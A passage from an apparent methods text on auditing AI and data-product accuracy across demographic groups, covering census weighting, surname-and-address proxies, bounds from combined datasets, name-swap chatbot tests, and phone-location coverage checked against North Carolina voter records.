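*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply defending the Facebook survey, argues that no single number can measure how well a survey suits every purpose. For deciding which places need resources, it estimates that the survey was worth thousands or tens of thousands of random responses a week. The general point is right, because an error of the same size everywhere cancels out when someone compares places, as it would when someone compares an AI model's accuracy between groups. But an auditor can't assume that the errors are equal. Bradley and colleagues found that the correlation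 between the Facebook survey's ranking of states and the official ranking was only 0.31 in March 2021, though it rose to 0.78 in May.

### Weighting without an outside check

Uruguay's 2023 census missed an estimated 10.3% of the population, and it missed poor people more often than rich people. In Montevideo, the capital, it missed about 18% of people in the poorest areas and 3% in the richest. The statistical office used government records to add about 350,000 missing people to the count. Because those records gave only sex, age and approximate location, and not education or housing, the office weighted the households that the census had reached, using the method described in *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (Ferreira and Goyeneche, 2026).

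The office first estimated participation in each of about 4,500 small areas. Households that had answered online still needed a visit from a census worker to link their answers to a dwelling. Where workers often failed to make that link, the office assumed they had also missed many of the households that had not answered online. It gave households in those areas larger weights, up to 2.5. It then calibrated the weights to population totals by sex, year of age and department, the country's largest administrative unit.

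Weighting raised the estimated share of people living in informal settlements from 4.5% to 5.5%, and the share in homes made of inadequate materials from 17.3% to 18.1%. Both changes are in the expected direction, because a follow-up survey had found that the census missed more people in poorer areas. But that survey only measured how many people the census had missed and didn't check their living conditions. The estimate that 9.6% of the missing people live in informal settlements comes from the weighting itself, so it can't confirm that the weights are right. Of the two official studies, only Statistics Canada's had an outside check on the weighted answers.

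The follow-up survey exposed an error in the totals available for calibration. In scattered rural areas, the government records implied that the census had missed less than 4% of people, but other evidence put the figure at roughly 20%. The records had placed too many of the missing people in towns. The office did not calibrate to totals for individual localities because that would have made the weighted data match the wrong figures exactly.

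None of the AI evaluations described in earlier sections could be checked against anything comparable to an election result or an official vaccination count. In Wadekar and Reiter's experiment and the lung-cancer study, the researchers compared corrected results with known ones, but they had created the unrepresentative samples themselves. Neither test shows whether a weighted accuracy estimate from a real product's logs is close to the true accuracy in the target population.

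For the dictation system, a comparable check would start with a random sample of townspeople, including people who don't use the system. The auditor would lend phones to those without one, as Ipsos did with tablets, measure accuracy on the kinds of messages people normally dictate, and compare each group's results with the estimates from the weighted logs. A good match would be encouraging, but the auditor would need to repeat the check from time to time because the error can change. The Facebook survey's error grew from only a few points in January 2021 to 17 points four months later.

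## What can be learned when the logs do not record who belongs to which group?

The volunteers and voters in the previous section had stated their age, sex and education, but product logs often lack this information. An auditor might have 100,000 dictations from a city where a third of residents belong to an ethnic minority, but no way to tell which recordings come from members of that minority.

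Auditors usually use a proxy for group membership, such as a surname or an address. A proxy normally narrows a group's accuracy to a range. To get a single figure, auditors must also make an assumption about people who share the same surname and address, and that assumption can hide the accuracy gap they are looking for.

### Why the labels are missing

*§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, as published in August 2026 by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, generally bars creditors from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Other rules require lenders to collect some of this information for home mortgages and certain small-business loans. For credit cards and car loans, a lender can ask in order to test its own compliance, but must tell applicants that they do not have to answer.

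Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) report in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that American health insurers and hospitals lack race and ethnicity data for most of their patients. Collecting these data is expensive, and some people withhold them because they fear discrimination.

European Union law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not age or sex. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a permission to the AI Act to use such data to counter bias. According to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the change took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended an earlier permission.

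The new wording, in *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act, covers providers of high-risk AI systems and companies that build or use other AI, where bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A company may use the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias, if not sooner. An outside auditor would therefore probably have to ask the company to run the calculation. The article doesn't require anyone to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

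### From a surname and an address to a probability

The best-known American proxy method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, or BISG. It combines census figures on how common each surname is in each racial group with figures on where each group lives. Health researchers and financial regulators have used it widely, and it supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

For a person with surname $s$ who lives in area $g$, Bayes's rule gives

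$$P(A=a\mid s,g)=\frac{P(a)\,P(s\mid a)\,P(g\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}P(a')\,P(s\mid a')\,P(g\mid a')}.$$

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a country. A certain surname is five times as common among group members as among other people, and members are three times as likely as other people to live in a certain district. For someone with that surname in that district, the odds of belonging to the group change as follows.

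| Information used | Odds of belonging to the group | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the country | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Surname as well | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| District as well | 15 to 9 | 62.5% |

Multiplying the odds this way assumes that surname and address are independent within each racial group. The assumption would fail if a group's members in this district came mostly from a region where the surname is rare.

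### Why the likeliest group is a poor label

Since 62.5% is more than half, an analyst might simply count this person as a member. A stricter analyst might assign people to a group only when the probability exceeds 80% or 90%, and drop everyone else. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain why both practices bias the measured gap between groups. (This is a different Chen from the one who worked on the doubly robust estimator.)

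In one of their examples, two neighbourhoods have 100 loan applicants each, and the analyst knows only where each applicant lives. Loan approval corresponds to a correct output in an accuracy audit.

| Neighbourhood | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 people, 70% approved | 30 people, 80% approved | 73% approved |
| Low income | 30 people, 20% approved | 70 people, 30% approved | 27% approved |

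The true approval rates are 55% for the advantaged group and 45% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 10 points. Assigning everyone to their most likely group labels everyone in the high-income neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the low-income one as disadvantaged, so the measured gap is 46 points (73% minus 27%). In a more extreme example, the lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other, which produces a measured gap of 100 points when the true gap is 40.

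The labelling errors are related to the outcome. Disadvantaged people who live in the richer neighbourhood get more loans than others in their group, and these are the people the method wrongly places in the advantaged group.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' stated race. The public records omit names, so the proxy was the racial mix of each applicant's census tract, a small local area. Assigning people to groups by threshold made approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants look too low, which exaggerated their gap with white applicants. The main cause was that Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their own group predominated than elsewhere.

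Stricter thresholds generally increased the exaggeration. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applications without a label from 6.5% to 63%. Using a strict threshold on logged data would create a new coverage gap, because group members in mixed areas would drop out of the test. A low threshold isn't reliably safer, because its smaller error in the mortgage data came from two opposite errors that partly cancelled out.

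Chen and colleagues propose keeping everyone and using the probabilities as weights. With $Z_i$ for the proxy information about person $i$ and $p_i=P(A_i=a\mid Z_i)$, the estimate of group accuracy is

$$\hat\mu_W(a)=\frac{\sum_i p_iM_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

A person with a 62.5% chance of belonging to the group counts as 0.625 of a member. Counting people this way gives the correct gap of 40 points in the extreme loan example. In the table's example, it gives 18.4 points instead of the correct 10, which is still much closer than 46.

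With plenty of data, the error of this estimate approaches

$$-\frac{E\left[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf 1(A=a),M\mid Z)\right]}{P(A=a)},$$

where the covariance compares members with non-members who share the same proxy value. The error disappears if neighbours with the same surname get equally accurate results whether or not they belong to the group. If members get worse results than such neighbours, the estimate for the group is too high and the gap looks too small. Weighting by probability did understate the gaps in the mortgage data.

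This is a serious weakness in an audit of dictation, because the estimate hides part of the gap when a group's members get worse results than their neighbours, as they will if the recogniser handles their accent badly. If every district had the same mix of groups and the auditor had no surnames, everyone would have the same probability of belonging to a given group, and the measured gap would be zero however large the true gap was.

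Chen and colleagues note that the condition holds automatically when a formula makes the decision and the proxy information includes all of the formula's inputs, because people with the same information then get the same decision. This helps with auditing approval rates but not much with accuracy, which also depends on the correct answer, and that may differ between groups even when the inputs are identical.

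### The range that two datasets allow

Kallus and colleagues treat the problem as combining two datasets whose individual records are not linked. The logs contain proxies and results but not group membership, which comes from a census that also contains the proxies but not the results.

Suppose 60% of the users in an area belong to a group, each user has one case, and the model is right on 80% of the cases. Then among 100 users, 60 are members and the model is wrong for 20. The data do not determine how many of those 20 are members, and the table shows three possibilities.

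| Where the 20 errors fall | Members right | Members wrong | Others right | Others wrong | Group accuracy | Others' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on members | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 66.7% | 100% |
| In proportion | 48 | 12 | 32 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| None on members | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 50% |

If a group makes up 60% of an area's records and overall accuracy there is 80%, accuracy for the group lies between 66.7% and 100%. It could be 33 points lower than accuracy for everyone else in the area, or 50 points higher. Millions more records from the same area would not narrow the range, because they would only confirm the 60% and the 80%.

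Over many areas or surname-and-area cells, with $q_z$ as the share of users in cell $z$, $p_z$ as the group's share of that cell and $m_z$ as the accuracy there, the bounds on group accuracy are

$$\frac{\sum_z q_z\max(0,\;p_z+m_z-1)}{\sum_z q_zp_z}\;\le\;\mu(a)\;\le\;\frac{\sum_z q_z\min(p_z,\;m_z)}{\sum_z q_zp_z}.$$

These bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value between them is consistent with both datasets, so an auditor can narrow the range only with more information or another assumption. Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap between groups has a single possible value only if, in almost every cell, the proxy determines either group membership or the result. Otherwise, to get a single figure, the auditor must make an assumption, such as equal accuracy for members and non-members within a cell.

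How much the bounds reveal depends on how people are spread across cells:

| Group's share of the cell | Accuracy in the cell | Lowest group accuracy | Highest group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 79% | 84% |
| 60% | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| 5% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 98% | 60% | 100% |

The method is least informative about a small group whose members are spread thinly among other people, and many under-covered groups are like that. If errors outnumber group members in every cell, the lower bound on the group's accuracy is zero.

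Residential segregation makes the bounds much tighter. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of users. A group makes up 95% of users in the first, where the system is right 80% of the time, and 5% in the second, where it is right 95% of the time. The group's accuracy must then lie between 75% and 85%, and everyone else's between 90% and 100%. The auditor can be sure that there is a gap, but only that it is between 5 and 25 points. Weighting users by their probability of belonging to the group gives a gap of 13.5 points, but the data are also consistent with the other values in that range.

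Kallus and colleagues first applied their bounds to mortgage lending. They drew 14,903 applications from white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000, hid their race, and used county, income or both as a proxy for it. Because they knew each applicant's stated race, they could compare the bounds with the true gaps in approval. In comparisons of each group with the rest, every interval contained the true gap, but the intervals were wide and included zero. Using income as well as county narrowed them very little. Random sampling error was small, so a larger sample would hardly have narrowed the intervals either.

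They then also assumed that the relationships between income, race and approval change only gradually as income rises. With income as the proxy, this was enough to show that the approval rate for white applicants was either higher than the rate for Black applicants or about the same. It wasn't enough to determine the size of that gap, or whether white applicants had a higher or lower approval rate than Asian or Pacific Islander applicants.

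Their second study is closer to an accuracy audit because the correct answers were known. It used 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly from person to person. Doctors had found each patient's best dose by adjusting it over several weeks. The researchers built a model that recommended either a high or a low dose, divided at 35 milligrams a week, and measured how often it recommended a high dose for patients who needed one. They randomly split the patients in half, using one half for the results and the other for race.

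With genetic variants as the proxy, the bounds showed that the model was less likely to identify patients who needed a high dose if they were Asian. Adding the patients' current medications narrowed the bounds further and showed that the model did better for Black patients than for the rest. The comparison between white and Black patients remained unclear in every version.

The genetic variants worked well because they predict both race and the right dose. Product logs rarely contain a variable like that. In dictation, accent might predict both group and accuracy, but the auditor would need a second dataset that recorded each person's accent and group.

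Wide bounds may have a legal use in the European Union. A company that wants to use sensitive data under Article 4a must show that other data would not be enough, and a range from 0% to 100% would be good evidence that a proxy is inadequate.

### A census proxy among selected users

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows the group's share of each area's *users*, but the auditor normally gets that share from a census of *residents*. Kallus and colleagues note that the two datasets can have different mixes of areas, as long as the group's share within each area (or surname-and-area cell) is the same in both. Poor coverage can easily make these shares differ.

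Suppose 600 of an area's 1,000 residents belong to the group, and 10% of the group uses a dictation system, compared with 30% of other residents. The logs then cover 60 members and 120 others, so the group makes up a third of users but 60% of residents. The system is right for 30 of the 60 members and 114 of the 120 others, so its overall accuracy in the logs is 80%.

An auditor who uses the group's census share will conclude that its accuracy is between 66.7% and 100%, when it is actually 50%. The correct share, one third, gives wider bounds of 40% to 100%, which include the true value.

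The census proxy also hides the under-coverage. It assigns 60% of the 180 users, or 108 people, to the group and 72 to everyone else. The product then appears to reach 18% of the group and 18% of other residents, when the real figures are 10% and 30%. A proxy based on address alone can show that a product reaches fewer people in areas where the group is common, but not that it reaches fewer group members within an area.

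If group members use the product at rate $r_a$ and other residents at rate $r_b$, the group's share of users is

$$p_z^{\text{users}}=\frac{p_zr_a}{p_zr_a+(1-p_z)r_b}.$$

The bounds depend only on the ratio of the two rates of product use. An auditor who believes that other residents are between one and three times as likely as group members to use the product can calculate the bounds across that range. In the example, the result is 40% to 100%. A survey that asks about both group membership and product use could narrow the range of plausible ratios, though few surveys are large enough to estimate the ratio for individual areas.

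Surnames can provide a partial check on a group's share of users. Suppose half of the group's members but only 5% of other people have a surname from a list typical of the group. Then 32% of users would have a listed surname if the group made up 60% of users, and 20% would if it made up a third. An auditor who finds 20% in the logs can therefore infer that the group makes up a third of users. This assumes that members who use the product have the same mix of surnames as members who don't, which might be false if, for example, recent immigrants have more distinctive surnames and use the product less.

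Even a perfect correction describes only the group members who are in the logs. Estimating how many people are missing, and how accurate the model would be for them, requires other evidence.

### Changing the name and keeping the message

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) varied the user's name instead of trying to work out which group each user belonged to. They took the first message of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers to it as if the user had a different name, using names typical of men or women and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so a name could affect its answers even if the message did not mention it.

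The study covered six models and millions of conversations. The researchers also looked separately at 66 common tasks, such as writing a résumé, which together made up about a third of messages. A language model compared the answers, so fewer people had to read private conversations.

Eloundou and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by gender or race in answer quality, including accuracy. The language model detected harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers to random English messages. The highest rate, above 2%, came from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo when users asked for a story. The language model's judgements agreed well with people's on gender but less well on race, so the results on race are weaker evidence.

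Swapping names while keeping the message the same isolates the effect of the name. But, as the researchers acknowledge, group accuracy also depends on what people ask and how they write. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time on messages in standard English and 75% of the time on messages in a dialect. If a group's members write 60% of their messages in the dialect and other people write 10% of theirs in it, accuracy is 81% for the group and 88.5% for everyone else, a difference that swapping names would not detect.

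The messages also come from existing users, so the study tells us nothing about people who are not in the logs. OpenAI's later Signals statistics compare real users by first name, which is proxy inference and has the problems described above.

### When some people state their group

Where the law allows it, a company can ask its users which group they belong to, and some will answer. Even incomplete answers have advantages over a census proxy, because they come from the company's users rather than from all residents. They can show how common the group is among users in each area, and whether the system works worse for members than for other users in the same area.

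Suppose that, in the area with 180 users, all 120 non-members answer but only half of the 60 members do. The group then appears to be 20% of users instead of a third. Its measured accuracy is still 50% if refusals within the group are unrelated to errors. But if 20 of the 30 well-served members answer and only 10 of the 30 poorly served ones do, measured accuracy rises to 67%. Refusing to answer is a form of selection that distorts group accuracy in the same way as leaving the product.

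*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested how missing race and sex labels affect an audit's recommendation. The audits used American census survey data for four prediction tasks, including income and employment. Each audit compared up to five ways of training or adjusting a model, most intended to reduce gaps between groups, and an automatic rule chose one. Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of these labels, and in some runs hid more of them for smaller groups.

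Hiding group labels changed the chosen method in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with every label present and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the new seed also changed which people were in the sample. Still, a different choice after labels are hidden is weak evidence that the missing labels caused the change.

Tomar hid the group labels only from the methods that train and adjust the models and used all of them to measure the results, so the experiment doesn't show that auditors can measure group accuracy without labels. Even with complete labels, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy differed between two runs with different seeds in 58.4% of the baseline comparisons. An auditor who names a single worst-served group should therefore check whether the same group has the lowest accuracy when the audit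 is repeated.

### Finding badly served groups without labels

An auditor can also use an algorithm to look for groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, did this with a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They tested the model on 22,281 of their 223,228 images. An algorithm then sorted the test images into 15 clusters, using the model's predictions and features that a separate, non-medical image-and-language model had extracted from the images. The algorithm did not use the patients' age, sex or race.

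The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups the researchers defined from recorded information such as age, race and other illnesses. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the algorithm exposes larger gaps than conventional analysis does.

That conclusion depends heavily on one cluster, where accuracy was 61%. The model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly every image in this cluster. It detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly identified only 2% of the normal ones as normal. Because the algorithm had used the model's predictions to form the clusters, this one mostly contains the model's positive predictions, about 61% of which were right, and doesn't identify a kind of patient. Without this cluster, the lowest accuracy is 76% and the range is 16 points, only slightly more than the 14 points for recorded groups.

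The clusters mostly reflected how the hospital took the image, such as from the front or the side, and whether it showed tubes or other devices. They reflected demographic characteristics less. The recorded data showed accuracy of 91% for patients up to 60 and 84% for older patients, but no cluster stood out as a group of older patients.

Bissoto and colleagues could interpret the clusters only because the dataset was unusually well documented, with more than 80 recorded characteristics. Even so, they could not explain why the share of enlarged hearts that the model caught differed by 24 percentage points between two clusters with similar profiles. For product logs with no demographic information, the method could show an auditor which recordings to check more closely, but the auditor would still have to find out who made them. The clusters would also leave out people with no recordings in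 the logs.

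## Can a coverage gap be measured from outside the logs?

If coverage means the share of a group that does appear in the data, then

$$c_a=\frac{n_a}{N_a},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of group members in the logs and $N_a$ is the number in the target population. In the invented town, 100 of the 5,000 people aged 65 and over are in the test data, so their coverage is 2%.

A census can usually supply $N_a$. $n_a$ is harder to get, because logs without group labels give only the total number of people in them. The surname-and-address method from the previous section can't supply $n_a$, because it assumes that group members are as likely as their neighbours to use the product.

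An auditor can sometimes measure a coverage gap by using official records of an event that the logs also captured, such as an election in the case of phone-location data. If the records show who attended and which groups they belonged to, the auditor can compare attendance with the number of people in the logs at that place and time.

### Using an election to audit phone-location data

*Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu et al., 2020) audited data from SafeGraph, a company that collected locations from about 47 million American phones. The locations came from apps whose users had agreed to share them. Health agencies, cities and researchers used the data during the COVID-19 pandemic to see where people were going. SafeGraph gave researchers the number of visits to each place, such as a shop or a church, but did not know the visitors' age or race.

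North Carolina's voter records filled that gap for one day, the November 2018 general election. They list who voted in person on election day, with each voter's age, race and precinct. A data vendor estimated race for voters who had not stated it. The researchers linked precincts to polling places, and polling places to SafeGraph's list of locations, which gave them 539,607 voters at 558 places.

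Some people visit a community centre on election day without voting. To remove them, the researchers averaged SafeGraph's counts for the day before and the day after, and subtracted that average from the election-day count. The coverage of polling place $i$ is then

$$c_i=\frac{D_i-B_i}{V_i},$$

where $D_i$ is the number of devices SafeGraph recorded on election day, $B_i$ is the average for the two neighbouring days and $V_i$ is the number of voters. For example, if SafeGraph recorded 60 devices on election day, 35 the day before and 45 the day after, the election brought 20 extra devices. With 1,000 voters, coverage is 2%.

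The measure is noisy. Places with about 20 extra devices had between about 300 and 2,300 voters, so their coverage ranged from about 1% to 7%. Coverage still tended to be lower where more of the voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) and where more were not white (−0.11). Both relationships are weak, since a rank correlation of −1 would mean that coverage always fell as the group's share rose, and 0 would mean no consistent tendency. Age and race together explained about 4% of the variation in coverage.

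The subtraction could have created these correlations if it worked better at some places than at others. Suppose younger people tend to vote at busy community centres and older people at quiet fire stations. If the subtraction left some ordinary visitors in the count, the community centres would appear to have better coverage even if SafeGraph captured voters of all ages equally well.

That kind of error should also appear on days without an election. Coston and colleagues therefore ran a placebo test, repeating the calculation for 40 other weekdays in October and November. They used each day's device counts but kept the number, age and race of the election-day voters. For both age and race, the correlation was more negative on election day than on any of the other days. If election day were no different from the rest, it would have a 1 in 41 (2.4%) chance of having the most negative correlation.

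The placebo test can't detect a distortion that occurs only on election day. For example, if older voters' polling places are closed to other visitors that day, subtracting normal traffic removes too much and makes their coverage look too low. The researchers thought this unlikely because most polling places are public buildings.

To see what the gap could mean in practice, they imagined a health agency that distributed masks in proportion to SafeGraph's extra devices. They split the polling places at the median share of voters over 65 and at the median share of non-white voters.

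| Polling places | Share of voters | Share of masks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, more white | 25% | 33% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 35% | 33% | −5% |
| Older, more white | 18% | 19% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 21% | 13% | −37% |

The oldest, least white places would get 37% fewer masks than their share of voters warranted. Coverage was about twice as high at the youngest, whitest places as at these. Grouping by age alone would show a shortfall of only about 18% for the older half, and grouping by race alone would show about the same for the less white half. Both groupings understate the problem because the less white places tend to have younger voters.

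The audit used only 20.8% of the state's polling places. The researchers could not confidently match many of the others, and they excluded schools because traffic there varied too much from day to day. The voters they kept still closely resembled all the state's election-day voters in age and race.

More seriously, the findings are about places rather than people. Rural polling places might have both older voters and poor phone reception, which would lower coverage for voters of every age. The audit is also hard to repeat, because polling places change between elections and someone has to match much of the data by hand.

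### How a check by home area can hide the gap

SafeGraph had already published its own check and concluded that its data was "well-sampled across demographic categories". The company estimated each phone's home census block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents, from where the phone was most nights. It then assumed that the phone users in each area had the same demographic mix as the residents, added up the results across the country and compared the totals with the census.

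Li, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales*, give the calculation as a formula. If area $z$ has $D_z$ devices and $N_z$ residents, and a share $p_z$ of the residents belong to the group, the group's measured bias is

$$\frac{\sum_z D_zp_z\big/\sum_z D_z}{\sum_z N_zp_z\big/\sum_z N_z}-1.$$

A result of −0.05 means that the group's share of devices is 5% lower than its share of the population.

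Suppose two areas have 1,000 residents each. Older people make up 10% of the first and 40% of the second. In both areas the data covers 30% of younger people and 10% of older people, so it includes 280 devices from the first area and 220 from the second.

The check assigns 10% of the 280 devices and 40% of the 220 to older people, for a total of 116 of the 500 devices (23.2%). Older people make up 25% of the population, so they appear to be under-represented by 7%. They actually own only 50 of the devices (10%), so they are under-represented by 60%.

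Like the address proxy in the previous section, the check can detect differences between areas but not between neighbours.

Li and colleagues used this method on SafeGraph data from 2018 to 2022. They acknowledge its assumption but still report that people over 65 were not generally under-represented from 2020 onwards, and suggest older people may have caught up in phone use. Ownership surveys make equal coverage hard to believe. Coston and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 53% of Americans over 65 owned a smartphone, compared with 96% of those aged 18 to 29. For coverage to be equal at those rates, older owners would have to be 1.8 times as likely as young ones to appear in the data. The ownership gap had narrowed by 2026 but not closed.

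The two approaches have produced different results for the same state. *Comparative Analysis of Human Mobility Patterns* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a census comparison in North Carolina that found balanced sampling across demographic groups, as well as the voter audit that found lower coverage of older and non-white people. Later users can also put too much trust in an area-based check. *Time Profile of U.S. Neighborhoods* (2025), which introduces a dataset built from the successor to SafeGraph's data, cites estimated biases of about 5% or less as one reason to think that demographic bias has little effect on its measures.

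The same weakness affects corrections. A SafeGraph spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal that the company gives researchers tools to adjust for bias. According to Coston and colleagues, the company recommends an adjustment based on home areas. Such weights can restore each area's share of the population, but they can't correct for the under-coverage of older people within an area, because everyone there gets the same weight.

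### Estimating group coverage from area totals

An auditor who sees only that coverage is 28% in the first area and 22% in the second can try to work backwards. If the coverage of younger people, $c_y$, and of older people, $c_o$, is the same everywhere, total coverage in area $z$ is

$$c_z=c_y(1-p_z)+c_o\,p_z.$$

The two areas give two equations:

$$0.9c_y+0.1c_o=28\%,\qquad 0.6c_y+0.4c_o=22\%.$$

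The solution is 30% for younger people and 10% for older people, which is correct. Equivalently, coverage falls by 2 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of older residents. Extending that line gives 30% for an area with no older residents and 10% for an area with only older residents. With more than two areas, the auditor would fit the line by regression, a method called *ecological regression*.

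The calculation fails if coverage within each age group differs between areas. All three patterns in this table produce totals of 28% and 22%:

| Pattern | Younger, first area | Older, first area | Younger, second area | Older, second area | All younger | All older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates everywhere | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| No age gap within areas | 28% | 28% | 22% | 22% | 25.6% | 23.2% |
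| Older people better covered | 27% | 37% | 18% | 28% | 23.4% | 29.8% |

In the last pattern, older people have better coverage than younger people in both areas. The second area has lower coverage for everyone, perhaps because of poor reception, and it happens to have more older residents. The regression would still estimate coverage at 10% for older people and 30% for younger people. Mistaking a pattern among areas for a pattern among people is called the *ecological fallacy*.

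Area totals alone cannot show which pattern is right, as *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) explains. Without further assumptions, older people's coverage in the example could be anywhere from 0% to 64%.

An auditor could assume that, among areas with similar recorded characteristics, each group's coverage is unrelated to the group's share of residents. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) compares this kind of assumption to the one in causal research that the recorded variables account for all relevant differences. The auditor could compare areas with similar phone reception and income, but would have to assume that no other local difference mattered.

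A weaker assumption gives a range for the gap. Suppose older people have no better coverage than younger people in the same area, and people of a given age have no better coverage in areas with more older residents. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) shows that when the two relationships run in the same direction, an auditor can use area data to tell which group has lower coverage and to bound the difference. In the example, the smallest possible gap is the 2.4 points that the home-area check would find (25.6% minus 23.2%), and the largest is the 20 points from the regression. The last pattern in the table violates the first part of the assumption, so the auditor needs an outside reason to rule that pattern out.

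A regression line fitted to real data can give impossible estimates. Across the North Carolina polling places, the fitted line starts at 2.3% coverage where no voters are over 65 and falls by 0.028 percentage points for each additional percentage point of voters over 65. The line therefore gives −0.5% coverage for a place where every voter is over 65. Sampling error could explain the negative value, but few polling places are close to that extreme, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the line stays straight.

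Stanford Future Bay's *Sampling bias*, a university course text, fits the same kind of line to SafeGraph data from June 2020 for about 4,700 small areas around San Francisco. Taken literally, the line implies coverage of 6.7% for younger people and 5.4% for older people, but a difference that small could easily be chance. According to the text, the data may also under-count older people within areas in ways the regression can't detect.

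Group rates probably differ from place to place. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara, 2025) studied how much location data phone users produced in ten American cities. In Los Angeles, neighbourhoods with many Black residents produced up to 16.4% less data per typical user than the city's median neighbourhood, but in San Jose they produced at most 1.4% less. A high share of university graduates was associated with up to 7% less data in New York and up to 24.6% more in San Antonio. The study measured data only from people who were already included, so it is only indirect evidence about who is missing.

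*One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage directly by comparing two sources of phone data with the 2020 census in 2,478 Mexican municipalities. Data collected from many apps covered large municipalities better than small ones, while Facebook's coverage hardly depended on population size. An auditor should therefore be wary of applying a pattern found in one company's data to another's. For both sources, adding the coverage of neighbouring municipalities to a model that already included local demographics, income and internet access improved its predictions of coverage. Coverage therefore probably depends on local conditions that those variables miss.

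### Matching two independent counts

Census agencies need to know how many people they missed, and they can't look up the true population because the census is supposed to provide it. Many therefore carry out a second, smaller count soon afterwards and check which of the people in it were also in the census. If the second count finds $k_a$ members of a group, and $m_a$ of them are in the census, the estimated coverage of the group is

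$$\hat c_a=\frac{m_a}{k_a}.$$

If the census counted $n_a$ members, the estimated size of the group is

$$\hat N_a=\frac{n_a}{\hat c_a}=\frac{n_ak_a}{m_a}.$$

For example, a survey finds 500 members of a group, and 400 of them are in the census. The census therefore covers about 80% of the group, so if it counted 40,000 members, the group has about 50,000. Unlike the area-based methods, this one links individual people, and the survey records their group. It works if being in the survey is unrelated to being in the census among people with the same recorded characteristics.

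*Small domain estimation of census coverage* (Elleouet, Graham and colleagues, 2022) describes how New Zealand measures gaps in its census coverage. After the 2018 census, the statistical office, Stats NZ, interviewed people in 1,365 small areas and tried to match 31,600 of them to census records. The researchers modelled each person's chance of being missed from characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth. Someone with a chance $p$ of being missed gets an inverse-probability weight of $1/(1-p)$.

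Census responses missed an estimated 10.9% of people overall and as many as 35% of young Māori and Pacific men. After weighting, a man who responded from the worst-covered group would therefore count as about 1.5 people. These estimates are experimental and not official statistics.

The official gaps are smaller because Stats NZ added people from government records, as Uruguay did. Stats NZ's *Post-enumeration survey 2018* puts the net undercount after those additions at 4.4% for Māori, 4.9% for Pacific people and 3.3% for Asian people. RNZ (2024) reports that the 2023 census had a response rate of 87.6% and that the added records raised coverage to 98.9%. Such records would not help much in an accuracy audit, because a tax or school record contains no dictation to test.

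Net figures can also hide omissions, because people counted twice offset people who were missed. Infometrics (2024) reports that the 2018 census missed 171,800 people and counted 46,700 more than once. Infometrics (2026) reports that the 2023 census overcounted people aged 65 to 74 by a net 0.3%, but it may still have missed some of them. Product logs have the same problem if some people have two accounts.

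The main weakness of matching is that people who avoid the first count may also avoid the second. Elleouet and colleagues give the example of someone who had a bad experience with the census and doesn't open the door to the survey's interviewer. Suppose a group has 500 people who are easy to reach and 500 who are hard to reach. The census and the survey each reach 90% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half, so the census's true coverage is 70%. The survey finds 700 people, of whom 530 are in the census, so the estimated coverage is 530/700, or 76%. The group's estimated size is then about 925, which is about 75 people too few.

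Recording more characteristics helps only if they distinguish people who are easy to reach from people who are not. In the New Zealand study, the observed number of missed people fell outside the model's 90% prediction interval in 22 of 88 local areas, compared with about nine expected by chance. The researchers suspect that the model lacks some household characteristic, such as whether people live in apartment blocks.

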